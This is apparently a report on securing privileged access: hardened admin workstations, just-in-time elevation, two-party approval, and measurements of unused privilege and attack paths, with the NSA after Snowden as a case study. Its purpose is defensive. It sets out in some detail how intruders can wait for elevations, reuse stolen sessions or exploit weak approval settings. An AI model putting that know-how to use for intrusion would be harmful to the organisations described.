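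With device-bound login, the identity system checks the device as well as the person before it grants privileged access, using cryptographic keys held in a security chip in the workstation. The system can also require evidence that the machine started up with unaltered software. A thief who has an administrator's password but not their workstation cannot log in.

**Separate accounts.** Dana's administrative account can sign in only on the workstation, which does not accept Dana's everyday account. The administrative account should also have no mailbox, so that it cannot receive phishing emails.

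The build also includes disk encryption and a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the operating system. Microsoft's device guidance goes further than the *Configure* guide by calling for separate workstations, as well as separate accounts, for office work. Microsoft acknowledges that this is inconvenient.

### Microsoft's secure admin workstations

Microsoft chose the single-laptop design for internal use. Its secure admin workstation is a hardened laptop that runs one virtual machine for administration and another for email, documents and browsing. The company wanted a portable device partly because administrators have to keep it with them while they work.

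The administrator's laptop connects to a secure server, which connects to the isolated environment that hosts Microsoft's administrative tools. Having the laptop does not give an administrator any rights. Once a team has adopted the laptops, an access policy stops its members from using their privileges on any other device. Anyone still waiting for a laptop gets temporary access to one.

The software rules take the most ongoing work. Microsoft's engineers review and sign every application, script and tool before it can run on the laptops. At first, the hard part was finding out what software administrators were using so that the engineers could approve it. The reviews never end, since a web browser may have a new update every week.

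Microsoft also tried to control the supply chain by using a dedicated manufacturing line for the laptops and tracking custody of each one from the factory to its user. The factory built each machine for a named person, so Microsoft could not take one from ordinary stock. This made it hard to supply administrators in remote countries, and the company doubted it could extend the scheme to all employees with elevated access. Staff in China and parts of Europe also had connection and performance problems.

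Microsoft's employees were also used to a lot of freedom in how they used technology, and the company found that limiting it, even for security, could cause friction. It found that staff would adopt new tools if they understood the need for them, and it considered senior managers' full support critical in persuading them. Microsoft was also starting to look at a different approach for developers, who need more flexibility than administrators. AI researchers' needs are probably closer to those of developers.

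Microsoft cites two outside audits as evidence that the laptops work. In 2017 the machine was so locked down that the auditors could not run most of their baseline tests, and in 2018 an auditor reported having had "no chance". These are good results, and they show that the laptops were hard to attack by ordinary means. But Microsoft chose the quotations, and the audits were for Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certificate of basic security. The audits contain no figures on how many intrusions the laptops prevented, and a checklist audit is a much weaker test than an attack by an intelligence service with a year to work on it.

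### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The NCSC had already warned against browse-up, and in March 2025 it introduced a set of principles for the workstations themselves, *Privileged access workstations* (2025). The abstract for a talk by its staff, ONE Conference's *Admin Interfaces Under Siege*, describes the guidance as covering telecoms networks and the systems that run physical equipment, as well as ordinary office networks. The abstract also says that such controls are difficult to deploy at scale.

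The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has turned British advice into a binding rule. Following the NCSC, it sorts privileged work into four tiers by how much damage a compromise would do. Staff must use privileged access workstations by default for the top two tiers, which include control of the identity system and administration of critical databases that hold large amounts of sensitive information. For the lower two tiers, remote sessions must go through jump servers.

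The department also requires browse-down designs in general, so staff on the lower tiers must connect from a device as trustworthy as the system they manage. Reaching a jump server from an ordinary laptop would break that rule. It still makes sense to concentrate the expensive machines on the top tiers, because an organisation with a limited budget gets more from giving fifty of them to the right people than from giving everyone a weak version.

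DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy*, updated in June 2026, covers accounts that can modify AI training data or model weights. A benefits department worries most about tampering with a model. An AI developer worried about theft would also need to cover accounts that can read the weights, because read access is enough to copy them.

### What a separate workstation cannot fix

The most awkward dependency is the device management service, which belongs in Tier 0 under the clean source principle because whoever controls it controls the workstations and, through them, the domain controllers. If a company manages these workstations with the same service as everyone else's laptops, its help desk may be able to control the whole organisation.

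The people who run the management service need privileged access workstations, which the service itself manages. Because of this circularity, somebody has to build the first machine by hand, from installation media they have reason to trust. After that, the company can run a separate management service for the workstations, with very few administrators.

An organization can also require two people for dangerous changes, as DWP does for critical operating system privileges. In one suggested arrangement, one administrator enables a sensitive operation and only a different administrator can carry it out. Requiring this kind of two-party authorization for the management service would prevent an attacker with one stolen account from pushing malware to every workstation.

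Supply-chain attacks remain possible. An approved list stops unknown programs, but not an approved program whose maker has been hacked. Microsoft's engineers review what they sign, which helps, but security then also depends on their signing system. Few companies could commission a manufacturing line, so most have to rely on the manufacturer and control who handles the laptop between delivery and first use.

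Physical access to an administrator's workstation is hard to control because a desk is less secure than a data centre. Microsoft's *Implementing Secure Administrative Hosts* suggests that a small organisation might keep the workstation locked in an office or a desk drawer. Administrators also carry laptops through airports and hotel rooms. Disk encryption protects the files on a stolen machine that is switched off, but it does not reveal a recording device fitted to the keyboard. For Tier 0 work at an AI developer, a computer that never leaves a guarded room seems safer than a laptop the administrator takes home.

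The time that administrators lose to a second machine is partly a security problem, because people find ways around a machine that slows them down. Microsoft warns that overly strict security drives people outside the approved routes, and the *Configure* guide recommends installing every tool administrators need so they are not tempted to work elsewhere. If a tool is missing, Dana may copy a credential to the ordinary laptop to finish a job. Blocking connections from other computers prevents some of this, but it also leads to requests for exceptions, often urgent ones.

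A separate workstation also does not stop a dishonest administrator from misusing their access, and it does not block attacks that bypass administrators altogether. Microsoft notes that protecting privileged access does not address attacks on an application itself or on the service accounts it uses. If a program has permission to read model weights, an intruder who takes over that program can read them too.

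## What does just-in-time access do against an intruder who is already inside?

Just-in-time access makes a stolen administrator credential useless for most of the week, but it only delays an intruder who stays on the administrator's computer and waits for the next elevation. Stopping that intruder requires a further control, such as a clean workstation or an approval that covers a single named action.

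Large technology companies use temporary privilege for their own staff. According to Microsoft's *Using Azure AD Privileged Identity Management for elevated access*, the company does not allow persistent elevated access. Its directory administrators previously had it, until the company built a tool for temporary roles.

### One elevation, step by step

Suppose Dana, the administrator from the earlier examples, has to change a setting that requires the Global Administrator role, the most powerful role in Entra ID. Dana's company uses Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's service for temporary roles.

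1. Some time beforehand, another administrator made Dana eligible for the role. An eligible account has none of the role's powers until its owner activates it, and all of them afterwards. The eligibility can have an end date of its own.
2. Dana asks to activate the role, choosing a duration up to a set maximum and typing a reason. Dana can also limit the request to particular resources.
3. The service may ask for a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key.
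4. If the role needs approval, the approvers get an email. They have 24 hours to respond, according to Microsoft, and after that Dana has to ask again.
5. The service gives Dana's account the role within seconds.
6. Other administrators can receive a notice of the activation, and the service keeps a history of requests and approvals.
7. When the time is up, the service removes the role, again within seconds. Dana can also give it up early.

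Google follows much the same steps for the systems that run its products. Engineers who are eligible for a role request temporary membership in it, which typically lasts less than a day. Each request needs a business reason and another person's approval, and for sufficiently sensitive services the reason has to refer to an ongoing emergency.

Requiring a reason for access is more useful if something checks the reason. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets a company require a ticket number but does not check it against any ticketing system (*Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*), so an intruder can make one up. Google can link a request to a real bug or customer case. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes a support worker who cites a case number when looking at a customer's payment details, and software confirms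 that the case belongs to that customer.

### Three ways to issue temporary privilege

Active Directory grants most privileges through groups, so an organisation can grant temporary privilege by adding an account to a group for an hour. The design in Microsoft's *Privileged Access Management for Active Directory Domain Services* keeps these groups in a separate forest, much like the red forest. Domain controllers need a little time to copy a new membership to one another, but each checks the time limit itself, so the membership ends everywhere at once.

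Microsoft's *What's new in Active Directory Domain Services for Windows Server 2016* explains that domain controllers limit a login ticket's lifetime to the shortest time remaining on any of the account's temporary group memberships, so the ticket doesn't outlast any of them. If Dana has 40 minutes left in one group and 15 in another, the ticket lasts 15 minutes. Microsoft now recommends this product only for isolated networks.

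Cloud roles, like Dana's above, are the usual replacement. A company can set the maximum duration from 1 to 24 hours. Expiry is less exact than in Active Directory because, as Microsoft warns, an application may cache a role and keep giving access after the service has removed the role.

Linux servers can use short-lived certificates. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* describes one such system, built on SSH, the standard tool for logging in to these servers remotely. An engineer first logs in to a bastion host with two factors. The bastion then requests a certificate from an internal certificate authority, which signs it. The certificate lists the zones the engineer may enter, such as web servers or databases, and each server accepts it only if that server's zone is listed. Facebook suggests a lifetime of about 24 hours for companies that issue certificates automatically.

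The servers can check a certificate without contacting a central login service, so engineers can still log in when that service is down. Google designed *HIBA*, its extension of SSH certificates, to work without outside services for the same reason.

Facebook does not put the certificates on laptops, because it cannot fully control what employees run on them. This makes the engineer's key harder to steal, but the bastion still has the usual weakness of a jump server if the engineer connects from an ordinary laptop. Facebook also issues the certificates automatically to any engineer with the right permissions. There is no request or approval, so this is only part of just-in-time access.

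| | Directory group | Cloud role | Login certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the administrator receives | Timed group membership | Timed role | Signed certificate for certain servers |
| At expiry | Membership and ticket end together | Role ends within seconds, but some applications lag | New logins fail, but open sessions can continue |
| What an intruder would attack to grant access at will | The separate forest and its request software | Role settings and access policies | The signing key |

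### How long an intruder has to wait

Suppose Dana activates high privilege three times a week, for one hour each time. Dana's account then has high privilege for 3 of the week's 168 hours. A thief who copies Dana's password hash and tries it at a random moment has about a 1.8% chance of getting that privilege, compared with 100% if the account always had it.

An intruder with malware on Dana's laptop can wait for Dana's next elevation. If elevations occur at random, averaging λ per week, the chance of at least one in t weeks is 1 − e^(−λt). At three elevations a week, the chance of at least one within a week is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%, and the average wait is a third of a week, or 56 hours.

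| One-hour elevations | Share of time privilege is live | Intruder sees one within a day | Within a week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three a week | 1.8% | 35% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| One a week | 0.6% | 13% | 63% | 98% |
| One every four weeks | 0.15% | 4% | 22% | 63% |

Cutting each elevation to 30 minutes would halve the thief's chance, but would not change the waiting intruder's chance at all, because the formula depends on how often Dana elevates and not for how long. Elevating less often does help, but mainly against an intruder in a hurry. Even at one elevation every four weeks, an intruder who stays for twelve weeks has a 95% chance of seeing one, and the Australian Signals Directorate warned of intruders who stay for months or years. (Real elevations are not random either. If Dana updates the servers every Tuesday, the intruder only has to wait until Tuesday.)

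An intruder may need only one elevation to gain permanent access. ADMIN Magazine warns that temporary access protects an organisation only if its holder cannot use it to make their rights permanent, for instance by adding themselves directly to a privileged group. An intruder using Dana's session could do the same or create a new account, and the approval step would not catch this. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, a check from a security benchmark, requires approval for the role that controls other roles, but states that this protects only the activation of eligible roles. An organisation therefore also needs an alert for every permanent assignment.

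The intruder may not have to stay on the laptop. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), based on the firm's tests of real companies, points out that role activation protects only the moment of activation and does not cancel sessions already open. Someone who has stolen one of Dana's sessions can wait elsewhere until Dana activates the role, and the stolen session then also gains the role's powers.

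Expiry therefore stops thieves from using stolen credentials later, but it only delays an intruder who waits. This still helps, because many thieves sell credentials or try them in bulk, and a 56-hour delay gives defenders some time to find the malware. However, a state intruder can usually wait two or three days.

### Elevating from a clean workstation

If Dana elevates only on a privileged access workstation, an intruder on Dana's ordinary laptop will never find an elevated session there, however long they wait. Petri points out that the clean source principle requires this for temporary rights as much as for permanent ones. *Protecting the Keyboard*, a talk on these workstations by the consultant Desmond, treats temporary access as a separate control, useful partly because it shows who uses privileged access and when.

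The company has to enforce use of the administrative workstation throughout the session. Microsoft warns that a user can activate a role on an approved device and then use it from an unapproved one. A policy that applies only to holders of the role does not cover activation, because the user does not hold the role yet. Microsoft therefore recommends two policies, one for activating the role and one for signing in with it.

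Google's engineers are less keen on second workstations. Barrett and colleagues found that people end up wanting much the same features on both machines, and that running two sets of workstations for a limited group is expensive and hard to sustain once managers lose interest. This objection is serious because Google has plenty of money and skilled staff. It may apply less to an AI developer with a few dozen Tier 0 administrators, but a workstation programme still needs lasting support from someone senior.

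### Asking a second person

Two-party authorization, which Google calls multi-party authorization, requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. According to Barrett and colleagues, it catches honest mistakes, discourages dishonest employees, and forces an outside attacker either to compromise another person or to get a harmful change past a reviewer.

Requiring approval for a whole role stops the intruder on Dana's laptop from starting an elevation of their own, but not from using one of Dana's. Suppose Dana asks for an hour as Global Administrator to fix a real problem, and a colleague, Sam, rightly approves. The intruder can use that hour too, so their chance of seeing an elevation within a week is still 95%.

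The second person can do more by staying while the work is done. Monzo (2023), a British bank, wanted engineers to elevate their access in pairs when they had to make urgent changes that no automated process covered. If both engineers watch the session, one may notice a command that the other did not type. This takes two people's time, so it suits rare emergencies better than daily work.

Approvers also have to be able to refuse requests. Barrett and colleagues consider the system "of little value" otherwise, and note that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

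### What happens when approvers get tired

Google's accounts give no measured rate at which approvers wrongly accept malicious requests, but suppose it is 5%. If each request has the same independent chance of approval, an intruder who makes ten requests has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one approved. With twenty requests, the chance rises to about 64%.

The approver's decisions on successive requests are probably not independent. A good approver would become suspicious after a couple of odd requests, which would lower the figure, but an intruder can raise it by asking on a busy afternoon or copying the wording of Dana's earlier requests.

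Malicious requests are also harder to catch when there are many legitimate ones. Fifty administrators who each request elevated access three times a week make 7,800 requests a year. If ten of those were malicious, that would be about one in 780, and someone who has approved several hundred harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

Compass Security recommends approval and activations of two to four hours for the most powerful roles. For the everyday roles that a help desk uses, it accepts activations of 10 to 12 hours with no approval or notification, because constant requests would tire people without adding much security. Google reduces the number of requests by letting harmless commands run without approval.

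The response to a refusal probably matters more than the error rate. If approvers deny a suspicious request without reporting it, the intruder can try ten times. If every suspicious request goes to the security team, and the team investigates before the intruder can try again, the intruder gets one attempt with a 5% chance of success. Requiring two independent approvals would also help, by reducing the chance per attempt to 0.25% and the chance over ten attempts to about 2.5%. These figures assume that both people must approve and that neither relies on the other's judgement.

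### Approving one named action

An approver can judge a specific command much better than a request for an hour of unlimited access. Google uses programs called safe proxies, which sit between engineers and servers and run approved commands on the engineers' behalf. Google's example is an engineer's request to stop a job, a program running across its data centres.

The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group, the administrators' leads. Once a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and returns the result. The servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, except in an emergency.

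When an approval covers only the engineer's command, an intruder on the engineer's laptop gains little by waiting for one. To run any other sensitive command, the intruder has to ask an approver, so success depends on the approver's chance of making a mistake rather than on the 95% chance of seeing an elevation.

Most of Google's staff have no direct command-line access to production machines. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep it for the hardest problems, but each use needs another person's approval. Temporary memberships for the most critical services have become so rare that a security team reviews every one. As an exception, Google stores keys offline for getting back into its own systems after a lockout.

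Google estimates that its wider programme to stop people from changing production systems directly could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. This is evidence about accidents, and Google has not published a similar figure for intrusions.

Named actions work best when engineers know in advance what they will need to do. For unexpected failures, Google lets an engineer run an unusual command after another person approves it. But an approver who sees only "run this script" learns little about what the script does. Research code changes constantly, so an AI developer would have this problem more often than a company whose engineers mainly restart web servers.

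### Approving from a second device

The people who request and approve access usually have the same kind of computer, managed by the same central service. Barrett and colleagues consider this a key weakness of multi-party authorization, because an attacker who can compromise one of these machines may be able to compromise several or all of them. An intruder on both Dana's and Sam's laptops could make a request as Dana and approve it as Sam.

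Google addresses this by having the person who makes a request confirm it on a hardened phone, which it calls three-factor authorization. When someone sends a risky command from a managed desktop computer, the server runs it only with a cryptographically signed approval from a separate service. That service sends the command to the person's phone and signs the approval only after they have seen and accepted it.

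This differs from an ordinary login code because the phone displays the action. If malware on the desktop replaces Dana's command with another, Dana sees the wrong command on the phone and can refuse it. A prompt that shows only "Is this you?" would not help, because Dana is at the computer and expects a prompt.

Phones are also easier to lock down than general-purpose computers. Barrett and colleagues found that people tolerate restrictions better on phones, including a short list of permitted apps and extra network monitoring. The phone can only approve commands, so a thief who has just the phone cannot issue one.

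Confirmation on Dana's own phone gives no protection if Dana is the attacker. Approval by a second person protects against that, but may fail if malware has spread across the company's computers. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the two for a strong defence against most of these threats. Dana confirms on the phone, and a second person approves through an ordinary web page. An intruder would then have to compromise the phone or trick Dana into accepting the wrong command, and also get past the second person. This is much harder than waiting on a laptop for 56 hours, though a state might manage it.

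### Sessions that outlive their grant

Temporary privilege often lasts longer than its setting suggests. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Entra ID grants a user access to AWS accounts for one hour. The user can keep access to applications for up to another hour after that. A session opened just before this access ends lasts one more hour, so a one-hour activation can give up to three hours of access. AWS corrected its published figures for these windows in June 2025, which suggests they are easy to get wrong.

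If all three of Dana's weekly elevations lasted that long, privilege would be live for 9 of 168 hours, or 5.4% of the week instead of 1.8%. The difference can matter for model weights. The one-terabyte transfer in the earlier example takes more than two hours, so an intruder could finish it in a three-hour window but not in one hour. (An intruder could also copy the file in parts over several elevations.)

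AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations*, written for its temporary-access tool, recommends short sessions and points administrators to a way of ending them early. For the most sensitive access, automatically ending every open session when the grant expires would be sensible.

### Intruders who activate the role themselves

Someone who steals the credentials for Dana's eligible account may not need to wait for Dana to request the role, because they can request it as Dana. If the role needs no approval, they only have to pass the identity check.

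That check can be weaker than it looks, because Microsoft's basic setting may not ask for a second factor if the user has already given one in the same session. Compass Security found that many companies protect even their Global Administrators this way, and showed that a thief with a suitable stolen session could activate a role without further proof of identity. Requiring a fresh login at every activation makes this much harder, but Microsoft allows a grace period of several minutes after a login. Restricting activation to particular devices or network locations can prevent most misuse of that grace period, and approval by a second person protects against an intruder who controls Dana's own computer.

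Compass Security also found companies that had paid for the service without using it, or that protected Global Administrators but left other powerful roles permanently assigned. Some skipped other protections, reasoning that the service already kept their administrators safe. These mistakes may be the most common way just-in-time access fails, and an intruder needs no special skill to benefit from them.

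Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes a preview feature that lets AI agents hold and activate eligible roles under their own identities. If an agent activated a role 20 times a day at random times, an intruder on its machine would have a 57% chance of seeing an activation within an hour. If each activation lasted an hour, the agent would have high privilege for much of the day, which is not far from standing privilege. No person could review that many requests with much care, so limiting an agent to a few named actions is probably more useful than limiting how long each activation lasts.

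### The request system as a target

A system that can grant Tier 0 privilege belongs in Tier 0, like the password-storing servers described earlier. Desmond's diagram of routes to Active Directory includes both the access management system and the people who administer it.

The people who can weaken the rules are just as powerful. In Entra ID, an administrator of the access policies can remove the requirements for activating a role, even if they don't hold that role. Microsoft says to treat these administrators as highly privileged. Entra ID asks for a second factor if no policy exists, but not if someone has switched the policy off.

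AWS strongly recommends running its access request tool in an account with no unrelated software and very few users. Facebook advises keeping the certificate authority on a very secure server that only the security team can reach, because a thief with the signing key could make valid certificates for any server that trusts the authority. If a stolen certificate cannot be revoked, the last resort is to replace the authority.

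Google acknowledges that an adversary could take over a safe proxy, but says the proxy has no high privileges of its own and runs each command with the identity of the person who sent it. How much this helps depends on whether the server can verify that identity independently. If the server accepts whatever identity the proxy reports, a compromised proxy could impersonate any administrator.

Strict settings can also lock out the company itself. Microsoft warns that this happens if every top administrator is only eligible to activate the role, activation needs approval and nobody has named an approver. The default approvers are those same administrators, and none of them has an active role with which to approve a request. Companies keep emergency accounts partly for this reason.

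## How much privilege sits unused in large organisations, and how is it measured?

People and programs in large organisations use only a small part of the privilege they hold. Surveys since 2023 have found that they use between 1% and 4% of their permissions. These surveys come from companies that sell tools for removing unused permissions, and the percentages depend heavily on what the companies count. The best peer-reviewed study is much older and covers a single organisation, but it measured how far an intruder could get from a randomly chosen machine, which is more useful to know than the share of permissions used.

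The amount of unused privilege matters for just-in-time access because an organisation could remove unused rights, or grant them only on request, without slowing anyone down.

### Four measures

Suppose 40 people may read a storage location where a company keeps model files, and the logs show that nine of them did so in the past 90 days. The other 31 grants went unused, which is 31/40, or 77.5%. This is the most common measure, permissions granted against permissions used over a fixed period. There are three others:

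- The number of accounts with standing high privilege, such as permanent members of Domain Admins.
- The number of dormant accounts, which nobody has used for a set period. Microsoft's cut-off is 90 days without a login or without using any permission.
- The number of accounts with a control path to Tier 0, including accounts that have no high privilege of their own.

An account can score well on one measure of privilege and poorly on another. For example, a domain administrator who uses every permission daily has no unused privilege but a lot of standing privilege.

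The measured share of unused privilege also depends on whether a survey counts permissions or files. If a researcher can read 200 model files but reads only one, the software company Oso would count the read permission as 100% used, although the researcher opened only 0.5% of the files. The share of files is more informative about theft, because an intruder with that account could copy the other 199.

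### Why a short observation period overstates the waste

Some people need a permission only rarely. If someone uses it once a year on average, at random times, the chance of seeing at least one use in 90 days is 1 − e^(−90/365), or about 22%. In 30 days it is about 8%.

Suppose ten of the 31 idle readers in the example need the files about once a year, perhaps to test a backup or answer an auditor. A 90-day count would wrongly class about eight of them as not needing access, and a 30-day count about nine. The problem is worse for work that falls on a fixed date, because a record that runs from February to April will never include a December audit. A longer period creates the opposite problem, because a twelve-month record still counts someone who changed teams eight months ago as a user.

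Under just-in-time access, the company can make those ten people eligible to activate the rarely used permission when they need it, instead of deleting it or leaving it standing. If it wrongly assumed one of them didn't need the permission, that person loses a few minutes rather than a day's work.

### The published figures

Microsoft has published a series on cloud permissions since 2021. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) drew on risk assessments of organisations' cloud accounts, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) drew on what a Microsoft product found in customers' clouds during 2023. Both count "identities", meaning the accounts of people and programs.

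The newest comparable figures are in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, dated 19 March in Oso's press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026). Veza, an identity-security company, published its own analysis in December 2025. Its dataset contained more than 230 billion permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*. Sonrai Security's undated article *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* covers the clouds of large companies.

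| Publisher and date | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1% of granted permissions used; over 60% of identities inactive for 90 days |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities | 2% of granted permissions used |
| Veza, December 2025 | Over 230 billion permissions | 38% of accounts dormant; 8% with no owner in staff records |
| Oso, March 2026 | 2.4 million workers, 3.6 billion permissions | 4% of permissions used in 90 days |
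| Sonrai Security, undated | Large companies' clouds, number not given | 92% of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them in 90 days |

All of these companies sell software that finds or removes excess permissions, and much of the data seems to come from their own customers. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A company that orders a permissions assessment may already suspect a problem, but Oso argues that its sample consists of firms that take security seriously, so the typical firm would be worse than those sampled.

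The percentages also depend on how finely a cloud provider divides its permissions. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main clouds in one report and 51,000 in the next. An administrator who holds all 51,000 and uses 500 of them scores under 1%, and that score falls whenever a provider launches a new service, even if the administrator's work stays the same. Microsoft classes over half of all identities as having access to every permission and every resource, so very low usage figures are almost inevitable.

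Oso's 4% has a different weakness. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything at all during the 90 days, so the figure largely reflects people who have an account and never open the program. Workers who did something used 17% of their permissions, which is probably a better guide to how much excess a working account carries. (The two numbers multiply to 0.7% and not 4%, so Oso must have averaged them differently.)

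Sonrai's 92% is a share of identities, but the article's title wrongly describes it as a share of permissions. The article then applies the figure to all 11,000 identities at an imaginary company, as if every one held sensitive permissions.

Still, four companies with different data and methods all found a large excess of privilege, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong about that. They have not measured how much of it an organisation could safely remove.

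### Counting control paths

A company could delete every idle permission and still leave an intruder a route to Tier 0, because the route may consist entirely of permissions that people use every day. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) distinguishes an access graph, which shows who may use what, from an attack graph, which shows what an intruder could take over next. The distinction is valid, though SpecterOps sells software that draws attack graphs.

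An attack graph has a point for each account, group and machine, and an arrow from A to B if whoever controls A can control B. To count the accounts with a control path to Tier 0, an analyst starts at Tier 0 and follows the arrows backwards until the search finds no new accounts.

Suppose a company has 500 accounts, of which five are domain administrators and 20 are server administrators. A domain administrator has logged in to a server that the 20 control, and one of those 20 has logged in to a laptop on which all 500 accounts have administrative rights. Five accounts (1%) hold Tier 0 privilege, but all 500 have a control path to it. If the server administrator stops logging in to that laptop, the number of accounts with a control path drops to 25, or 5%, without anyone losing a permission.

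SpecterOps has found networks where every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because nobody used the rights. An audit would list them as a few more unused permissions among thousands, but an intruder with any employee's account could use them to collect credentials from every workstation.

Peer-reviewed measurements of this kind are rare, partly because the data would show attackers how to break in. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft study, built an attack graph for one unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using login records from eight and a half days in March 2007. It counted the machines an intruder could take over one after another, not the paths to Tier 0, a term Microsoft had not yet introduced.

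An intruder could compromise more than 1,000 other machines from 981 of 1,000 randomly sampled starting machines, assuming that people who log in to a machine once will eventually do so again. An intruder starting from a typical machine still reached over 700 others within a day under the assumption most favourable to the defender, that credentials vanish immediately after each login and no login recurs.

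The Heat-ray software searches for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the software learns which kinds of change are acceptable before making the next batch. The number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable.

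Simpler rules did much worse with a similar number of proposals. Removing administrative rights from groups with both many members and many machines left about 503 dangerous machines. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left about 776, and doing both left about 240.

The study calculated these reductions on the graph, using data from one organisation nearly twenty years ago. It left out software flaws, which would add routes. The short record probably understates the original danger, because a longer one would have included more logins and so more arrows. A short observation period therefore understates control paths, while it exaggerates unused permissions.

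More recent figures are less well documented. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), cites an estimate from a 2025 publication by Atkinson of SpecterOps that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to Tier 0. The thesis does not describe the sample.

In its 2024 report, Microsoft found that 88% of customers testing one of its products had a path to some critical asset. It found elsewhere that 58% of organisations had at least one attack path, presumably in a different group of customers. The average organisation had 351 paths, but 42% had none and 7% had more than a thousand, so a few organisations must account for much of that average.

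### Service accounts and other programs

Security companies call the accounts that programs use non-human identities, a category that covers service accounts, cloud workloads, access keys and bots.

Non-human identities usually outnumber human users, but estimates of the ratio vary. Veza found 17 for every human user. Microsoft's 2024 report gives a ratio of ten to one, but its totals of 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human identities work out to about five to one.

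Estimates of how many non-human identities have excessive privileges vary even more. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) quotes research by Entro Labs, another vendor, which found that 97% of non-human identities had excessive privileges and that just over 5.5% of those in AWS were full administrators. Microsoft's figures for 2023 imply that about 40% of workload identities could perform any action on any resource. Entro Labs and Microsoft are almost certainly using different definitions.

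Veza reports that 0.01% of non-human identities control 80% of all cloud permissions. In a company with 50,000 such identities, that would be five accounts, few enough to review by hand.

Unused service accounts tend to linger because a program often falls out of use gradually, with no departure date like an employee's to prompt someone to close the account. Its credentials may also be written into other software, so whoever deletes the account cannot be sure what will break. Microsoft reported that the inactive share of workload identities fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023 and credited its own product, though a change in the mix of customers could explain some of the drop.

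The form of just-in-time access that people use does not suit programs. A backup tool that runs at 3 a.m. cannot type a reason, touch a hardware key or ask a colleague for approval. If a company lets the tool skip these steps, an intruder who controls it can skip them too. But programs are predictable, so a company can study what access each one uses and remove the rest, provided the study lasts long enough to include rare jobs.

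Dunagan and colleagues describe a way to give a program temporary privilege without a prompt. Some maintenance scripts in the organisation they studied used one powerful account to log in to many machines, so an intruder on any of those machines could steal the account. In the replacement, the powerful account connects remotely without leaving a reusable credential and creates a temporary local administrator account on each machine. The script runs under that account and then deletes it. Converting one script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

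In Microsoft's 2023 data, more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one rented server with access to every storage location in the account. At an AI developer, that would include any location that held model weights.

AI agents add another group of program accounts. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had seriously over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services could take on. Oso warns that an agent given an employee's account also gets all the permissions the employee never uses, and may try them. The worry is sensible, but Oso bases its comparison of people with agents on argument rather than measurement. It recommends giving each agent its own account with minimal permissions, starting with read-only access.

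### The National Security Agency after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied about 1.5 million sensitive documents. In June 2013 the agency began a programme called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. Two of these were to reduce the number of people with privileged access and the number of data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move files on or off a system. The agency's director wanted everything finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

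The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit requested by Congress, examined the seven initiatives that the office considered most important for controlling privileged access. The public learned of the audit after its declassification, when FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) and others reported on it. The exact numbers of users are still secret.

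According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the NSA had not known how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. After the leak, between July and September 2013, it removed privileged access from a large group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. This was a good way to find out who needed the access, although the agency did not do it for everyone.

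The NSA then reported the resulting count as a reduction, but the auditors considered it a baseline from which the reduction should have started. The agency recorded completion in July 2013, while people were still reapplying. Once it had a reliable count, the number of privileged users rose steadily through May 2016, when the audit's chart ends.

Much the same happened with the data transfer agents. The list of agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in January 2014 the agency made everyone apply again. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, and it declared the initiative complete in March. It then approved more and more agents over the following year.

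The agency did better in other areas. It set up a tiered model for administrators. It also began to require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms, though the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. It introduced a second login step for some administrators, but not for all high-risk ones.

The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that it had acted in a hurry and its work changes daily. The auditors accepted that nobody can eliminate insider threats, but blamed the lack of a plan with a way to measure completion. The audit counted the people who held privileged access, not how often they used it, so the rise in their number may have been justified. But three years later the NSA could not show that it had cut privileged access, though it had more reason to do so than almost any other organisation.

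### Why unused rights come back

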